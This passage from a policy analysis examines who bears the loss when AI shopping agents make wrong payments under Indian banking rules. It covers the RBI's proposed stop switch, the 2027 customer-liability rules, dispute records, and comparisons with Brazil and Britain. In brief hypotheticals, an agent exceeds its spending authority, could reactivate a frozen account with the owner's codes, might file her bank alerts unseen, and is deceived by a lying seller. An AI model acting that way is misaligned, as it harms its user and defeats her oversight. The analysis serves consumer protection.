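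The draft's clause, as IANS quotes it, begins with "immediate disablement of all outward future debits" but then excludes "ongoing recurring payment mandates and standing instructions" and debits the bank makes to recover charges or loan instalments. The exclusion would let a customer stop a thief without missing an insurance payment, but it could also leave an agent with access to money.

The clause mentions neither Reserve Pay nor AI agents, so the table gives the most likely reading of its words.

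| How the agent pays | After Alice uses the switch |
|---|---|
| With Alice's own PIN | Blocked, because the bank treats it as her payment |
| From a new Reserve Pay block | Blocked, because she can't create a new mandate |
| From an existing Reserve Pay block | Unclear |
| Through UPI Circle | Probably blocked, because it is a new debit from her account |
| Under an existing recurring mandate | Continues |

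One reason to block Reserve Pay is that each purchase is a new debit and doesn't recur on a fixed schedule. But Alice has already authorized a mandate, and the merchant, not Alice, starts each debit. MK describes the switch as blocking "customer-initiated" debits, so it seems these payments would still go through. If existing reserves stayed active and Alice had 10,000 rupees reserved with each of four shops, her agent could still spend up to 40,000 rupees after she used the switch.

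Pine Labs' P3P builds on UPI mandates, so an agent that buys gold under a recurring mandate could keep buying it. Alice would have to cancel that mandate separately to stop the purchases.

The RBI could settle the question by stating that the switch stops all further debits from funds blocked under Reserve Pay. It could also require banks to stop payments by agents under any mandate, but they would need to know which payments came from an agent. In Reserve Pay, the bank sees only the merchant's request, so a stop switch for agents depends on giving them separate credentials.

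Turning the switch off can reasonably take longer than turning it on, which should be quick and easy. MK reports that turning it off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on, and that banks could add a cooling period. If an agent could use Alice's banking login and read her one-time codes, it might be able to reactivate the account itself. A fingerprint would be safer because the agent would have to involve her. Rediff's *RBI Suggests Lagged Credit and 'Kill Switch' to Fight Payment Fraud* (2026) reports that the April proposal also mentioned a branch visit.

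Alice may also hesitate to use the switch because it would stop her own payments as well. Cancelling one agent's credential would do less harm, so she could do it at the first sign of trouble and keep the switch for emergencies.

Yadav reports that the draft exempts payments banks, small finance banks, regional rural banks and local area banks, so not every customer would get these controls. The exemption would cover Airtel Payments Bank, one of the two banks in the ChatGPT shopping pilot.

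### What each control leaves open

| Control | Failure it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credential | The bank can't tell the agent from its owner | The owner may still share her PIN |
| List of payees | Money goes to a stranger | The wrong goods from a permitted shop |
| Limits on each payment and in total | Very large losses | Small wrong purchases |
| Reserving money in one step | Several agents overspend a shared budget | Spending that the shared record doesn't cover |
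| Expiry date | Authority the owner has forgotten | Mistakes before that date |
| Approval of large or unusual payments | Costly or strange purchases | Mistakes that look normal or that the owner misses |
| Cancelling one agent's credential | Repeated mistakes by that agent | Purchases it has already made |
| RBI's proposed stop switch | New payments by a thief or an agent with the PIN | Recurring mandates and possibly Reserve Pay blocks |

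## Who bears the loss and how mistakes are repaired

Cancelling an agent's credential stops its next payment but does not return the money it has already spent. Whether Alice gets that money back depends on what went wrong.

| Dispute | Example |
|---|---|
| Alice never authorized the agent | A thief links an agent to her account |
| The agent exceeded its authority | It spends 9,000 rupees on groceries when she allowed 2,000 a week |
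| The agent stayed within its authority, but someone deceived it | A seller lies about stock, and the agent buys a dearer rice cooker |
| A system fault charged or refused her | Money leaves her account but never reaches the shop |

The RBI's liability rules do not mention AI agents. A bank would have to fit each of these cases into categories written with human fraudsters and careless customers in mind.

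### The RBI's rules from January 2027

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) rewrote its rules on electronic fraud in June 2026. The new rules cover seven types of bank and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the RBI's *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability’* (2026). Until then, the older rules apply, which cover only payments the customer did not authorize. If the fault lies outside the bank, the customer must report it within three working days to get a full refund.

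The table follows the Reserve Bank of India's *Local Area Banks* directions (2026). The Reserve Bank's *Payments Banks* directions (2026) have nearly identical clauses. A summary by the law firm ELP, *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), describes the same main protections for customers of commercial banks such as HDFC.

| Cause of the fraudulent payment | Who bears the loss |
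|---|---|
| The bank's negligence, such as a security breach or a missing alert | The bank, even if the customer never reports it |
| A fault elsewhere, such as at a payment app or phone company | Not the customer, if she reports it within five calendar days; after that, the bank's policy decides |
| The customer's negligence, such as sharing a PIN | The customer until she reports it, less any compensation |
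| Any unauthorized payment after her report | The bank |

The bank must prove that the customer is liable, and it must decide a domestic complaint within 45 days. If it owes her a refund, it must backdate the refund to the day of the payment so that she loses no interest.

Negligent customers who lose up to 50,000 rupees can also claim 85% of the loss, up to a maximum of 25,000 rupees (about $260), if they report the fraud to their bank and the national cybercrime service within five days. On a loss of 5,000 rupees, a customer would receive 4,250, of which the RBI would pay 3,250 and the two banks 500 each. A loss even one rupee above the 50,000 limit does not qualify for this compensation.

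The scheme covers only losses in its first year, and each person can claim only once in their lifetime. That suits the victim of one serious scam better than the owner of an agent that makes many small payments. If Alice claimed 425 rupees for a 500-rupee loss, she would use up her only claim.

### When Alice never authorized the agent

Suppose a thief links an agent to Alice's account through UPI Circle. If her bank skipped a required check, it owes her a full refund. If the weakness was in her payment app, she is also entitled to a full refund, provided she reports the payment in time. The RBI's list of outside companies whose faults can entitle her to this refund includes payment apps, payment gateways and phone companies. The list ends with "etc.", so it could plausibly include the company that provides an agent. The rules give the seller no direct duty to Alice.

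Alice's position is weaker if she unintentionally helped the thief. The RBI's examples of negligence include "providing credentials for carrying out transactions to another person", whether the customer does so intentionally or not. A bank could argue that giving an AI agent a PIN also shows a lack of reasonable care, even though an agent is not a person. Alice might then bear the loss even if the thief stole the PIN from the agent's developer.

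Alice could also miss the deadline, because the five days start when the payment is made, not when she notices it. Banks are required to send a text message only for payments above 500 rupees. They must also e-mail an alert to every customer whose address they have, but an agent that sorts Alice's mail might file it before she sees it.

### When the agent exceeds its authority

Who bears the loss depends largely on which limit the agent broke. If UPI Circle let an agent make a single payment of 6,000 rupees, above NPCI's 5,000-rupee limit, the bank would have failed to apply a required control and should refund the customer.

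The 9,000-rupee grocery order exceeded only the limit in Alice's instruction. She would say she never authorized it. Her bank would reply that she authorized a 10,000-rupee block with that grocer. The bank probably has the better argument, because the block is the only authorization it could check. The payment app would have a similar defence if it had passed on a correct request.

RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra described the compensation scheme as broader than it is in the final rules. News Arena India quoted him as saying that a customer would receive compensation "as long as the transaction was unintended and the money has been lost". The final rules instead cover payments the customer did not authorize, payments a third party made with credentials obtained by fraud, and payments the customer approved under coercion or duress. The last two categories would not cover a payment made because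 an agent misread a pack size, since that mistake involves neither fraud nor coercion.

The grocer could cite India's Information Technology Act of 2000, which attributes an electronic message to a person if it was sent by a system programmed on their behalf to operate automatically. It is debatable whether that describes an agent that chooses its own purchases. In practice, Alice would probably have to rely on the grocer's returns policy, which may not cover fresh food.

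That leaves the agent's provider. Under the Consumer Protection Act, 2019, customers can seek compensation for deficient services, but the Act excludes services provided free of charge, so Alice might have a claim only if she pays for her agent.

### When someone deceives the agent

Deceiving an agent does not fit the RBI's definition of fraud well. The seller who lies about stock never obtains Alice's credentials, and nobody threatens her. The bank and the payment app carry out a valid request within her limits.

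Even a deceived human may have trouble meeting the definition, which refers to approval under "coercion or duress" and does not mention deception. But elsewhere the rules count ignoring a bank's clear scam warning as negligence, which suggests that the RBI meant to include at least some payments customers were tricked into making. This matters because most digital payment frauds now involve customers who authorize the payment themselves, according to the RBI's April 2026 discussion paper.

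Alice's strongest claim would be against the seller. Indian consumer law treats a false statement about goods as an unfair trade practice, and it is no excuse that software read the statement. But she would have to show what the product page contained when her agent visited, and a dishonest seller can change the page afterwards. A claim against the agent's provider would raise the question of how much manipulation a competent agent should resist.

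### When a system fault charges or refuses her

Ordinary technical failures have the clearest rules. Since 2019 the RBI has required banks to reverse a UPI payment automatically if the money leaves the customer's account but the shop gets no confirmation. Banks have five days after the transaction date to do this, and then owe the customer 100 rupees for each day of delay. If Alice's money came back on the eighth day after the transaction, she would receive an extra 300 rupees. For a transfer to another person, the limit is one day.

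If an agent had reordered after no confirmation arrived, and both payments went through, the automatic reversal would not help because neither payment failed. Alice would need a refund from the shop, and if the shop had also sent the goods twice, it could reasonably ask for one set back first.

The 2019 rule also provides no compensation when the system refuses a payment before any money moves. A shopper who could not buy medicine during the April 2025 outage was owed nothing under the rule because no money had left their account.

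### Who should answer for the agent?

A bank that provides its own agent can less easily deny responsibility. In a report published in August 2025, a Reserve Bank of India committee recommended that regulated firms stay liable for the autonomous AI they deploy, as they are for other operational risks. It also called for them to compensate customers harmed in AI incidents. Lawyers at Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan note the report's "tolerant supervisory stance" on first-time errors by firms with adequate safeguards. That leniency concerns penalties, so it should not reduce customers' compensation.

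The report is only advisory, as Legal 500 points out, and it does not divide responsibility between financial firms and AI developers. It also provides little help to Alice if she installed a technology company's shopping agent, because her bank did not deploy the agent and the RBI may not regulate the company.

Companies disagree about how to fill this gap. Mohanty found that developers of the most advanced AI models want responsibility to lie "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which in practice means with the deployer, the business that puts the agent to work. Developers argue that they see little of what happens in a customer's systems and that their contracts often forbid them to look. Deployers reply that developers hold the power, since they design the safeguards and decide how others may use their models.

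Each argument is sound for a different kind of failure. If a model update made thousands of agents misread pack sizes, only the developer could have tested for it beforehand. If a grocer's app gave its agent no spending limit, the grocer could easily have prevented the loss. Users can be at fault too, for instance by using an agent to commit fraud.

None of this helps Alice if she has to work out whose fault it was before anyone will pay her. In *When Your AI Spends Your Rupees, Who Is Responsible?*, Ravid imagines the bank, the app, the AI provider and the merchant each showing that it did its own job correctly. He proposes giving the customer one point of contact and having the companies divide the cost among themselves later. The RBI's compensation scheme already works much this way. The customer's bank pays her within five days of receiving her application and claims the other parties'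 contributions every quarter.

NPCI plans a liability framework for the Unified Agent Protocol but has not published its terms, Apetrei reported in September. In late October, with the launch on hold, executives from Amazon Pay, Visa and the payment company Juspay were still calling for clear liability rules, according to Business Standard's *BFSI Summit* (2026).

### Why an instant payment is hard to reverse

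The recipient's bank credits a UPI payment within seconds, so a fraudster can withdraw the money or send it through several other accounts before the victim notices. Her bank cannot take it back from an account at another bank on its own, and the next account holder may have received it honestly.

Money is easier to recover from merchants than from private individuals. Banks and payment companies vet merchants in advance, and payment networks usually offer a chargeback, a procedure for disputing a payment and recovering it from the merchant. The RBI's discussion paper notes that ordinary transfers between accounts have no comparable safeguard. Since software using UPI Circle can pay only merchants, an agent's payments through it should at least be the better-protected kind.

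A chargeback works best when the goods never arrive. But if Alice's agent ordered 9,000 rupees' worth of food and the grocer delivered all of it, the grocer can show the order and win the dispute.

Another option is to delay the payment. In April the RBI suggested holding transfers above 10,000 rupees for an hour, during which the customer could cancel. The proposal exempts merchant payments, so it would not give Alice an hour to catch her agent's mistakes. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

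### Recovery in Brazil and reimbursement in Britain

Brazil tries to repay victims from the stolen money. Under Pix's special return mechanism, a victim reports the fraud to her bank, and the recipient's bank blocks whatever remains in the account. If both banks accept the claim after examining it, she gets the blocked money back. Criminals learned to empty the first account quickly, and in the mechanism's early years victims recovered less than a tenth of the money they disputed. Since February 2026, banks have also had to trace money that was moved on to other accounts.

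Since October 2024, the United Kingdom has required banks to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, whether or not the banks recover the money. A customer can claim up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Banks can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back about 88% of the eligible money lost in the first nine months.

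| | Brazil's return mechanism | UK reimbursement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the money | The recipient, if any is left to block | The two banks |
| Time to claim | 80 days | 13 months |
| The agent makes an honest mistake | Not covered | Not covered |
| A fraudster deceives the agent | Possibly covered | Unclear, because the rule concerns deceived customers |
| The seller sends poor goods | Not covered, as a commercial dispute | Not covered, as a private dispute |

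The two recovery rates are not directly comparable, because the British figure excludes claims not covered by the rule. The gap is still large enough to show how much victims gain when their refunds do not depend on recovering the stolen money. The British rule also gives the receiving bank a reason to close fraudsters' accounts, because that bank pays half of each claim.

Neither system was designed to cover losses caused by an agent. British banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, which is more than a full 10,000-rupee Reserve Pay block. A rule for agents would need to cover small losses and errors that involve no fraud, perhaps by requiring the agent's provider to refund any purchase that broke a limit the user had clearly set.

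### Which records settle a dispute

AP2's mandates and receipts can establish what an agent bought and which limits applied, but other questions need records that different companies hold.

| Question | Most useful record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Alice authorize this agent? | The log of how she linked it | Her bank or payment app |
| What did she ask for? | Her original instruction | The agent's provider |
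| Did a person or software approve the payment? | The credential used | Her bank |
| Did someone deceive the agent? | The pages and tool results it read | The agent's provider |
| Did the payment fail? | The final settlement record | NPCI and the banks |
| Did she report it in time? | The times of the alert and her complaint | Her bank |

The RBI's new rules deal well with the last of these questions. A bank must record when it delivered each alert and when the customer replied, and give her a complaint number with the date and time. If it rejects her claim, it must explain why and provide any supporting details.

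The agent's account of events has no such guarantee. Mohanty recommends that agents record what they did, in what order and with which tools, and describes an early proposal, AI Chain, in which each step would produce a record cryptographically linked to the previous one. An investigator could then work backwards from the loss, and removing a record would break the chain. The investigator could see that the agent read a false claim about stock, but not how much the claim influenced its choice.

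Better proof of authorization can hurt a deceived customer. A bank that has to prove Alice's liability can use a signed mandate to show that she approved the limits and that the purchase met them. More reliable signatures make it harder for her to argue that something went wrong, even though they aren't evidence of what the seller told her agent. Whoever decides the dispute should therefore ask separately whether she approved the payment and whether the information behind it was true.

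Ravid suggests that every autonomous payment produce a receipt stating why the agent chose the product, which permission it used and whether the seller had paid for influence. This would help Alice notice problems, but he warns that a machine's explanation may not accurately describe how it made the decision. A saved copy of the product page would be stronger evidence. Since the full log may contain her private messages, the agent's provider should be able to extract only the part about a given purchase.

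### Repairing a wrongful refusal

When an identity check wrongly stops a pension or a food ration, no payment has occurred, so the RBI's liability rules do not apply. To repair the mistake, somebody has to correct the record, restore the benefit and pay what the person missed. Different offices often control these steps, and completing one does not guarantee the next.

UIDAI can correct an Aadhaar record, and in late 2022 it reported resolving 92% of the complaints in its customer-service system within a week. An audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, which reached parliament in April of that year, found that UIDAI had no streamlined way of recording complaints, that those made to regional offices did not get its headquarters' attention, and that it settled some late. UIDAI introduced a new complaints system between the audit and its own report, so the later figure may reflect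 real improvement. However, the figure only measures how fast UIDAI closes complaints and doesn't show whether people received their food or money.

The auditors also objected to the fees for corrections. In 2018–19, nearly three-quarters of biometric updates were voluntary ones that people paid for, often after their fingerprints had failed. UIDAI could not tell whether the original scan had been poor, and the auditors recommended that it reconsider charging people who were not at fault.

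Restoring the benefit is up to the welfare department, and correcting one record may not be enough, as Ram Chander found in Haryana. An agent's log of failed checks could later serve as evidence that arrears are owed.

Arrears are easily forgotten when a mistake is repaired. Bhoja Mahto in Khunti did not receive the pension payments he had missed, whereas Airtel repaid its customers' subsidies with interest. The National Food Security Act of 2013 entitles people to a cash allowance from the state government if it fails to supply their grain. To collect it, someone refused at a ration shop would need proof that she had tried to buy the grain, but a machine that never listed her name may have no record of her visit.

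When a customer disputes a payment, the bank must answer by a deadline, date any refund back to the day of the loss, and prove it if it claims the customer is liable. The pensioners in Khunti and Haryana had to prove their cases to officials while their payments were stopped. Welfare departments could follow the banks' approach by continuing a benefit until they had shown that the person was not entitled to it, and by paying arrears automatically whenever they reversed a refusal. Some ineligible people would be paid for a few extra months, but recovering that money later would be easier than undoing the harm to a family that had missed meals.
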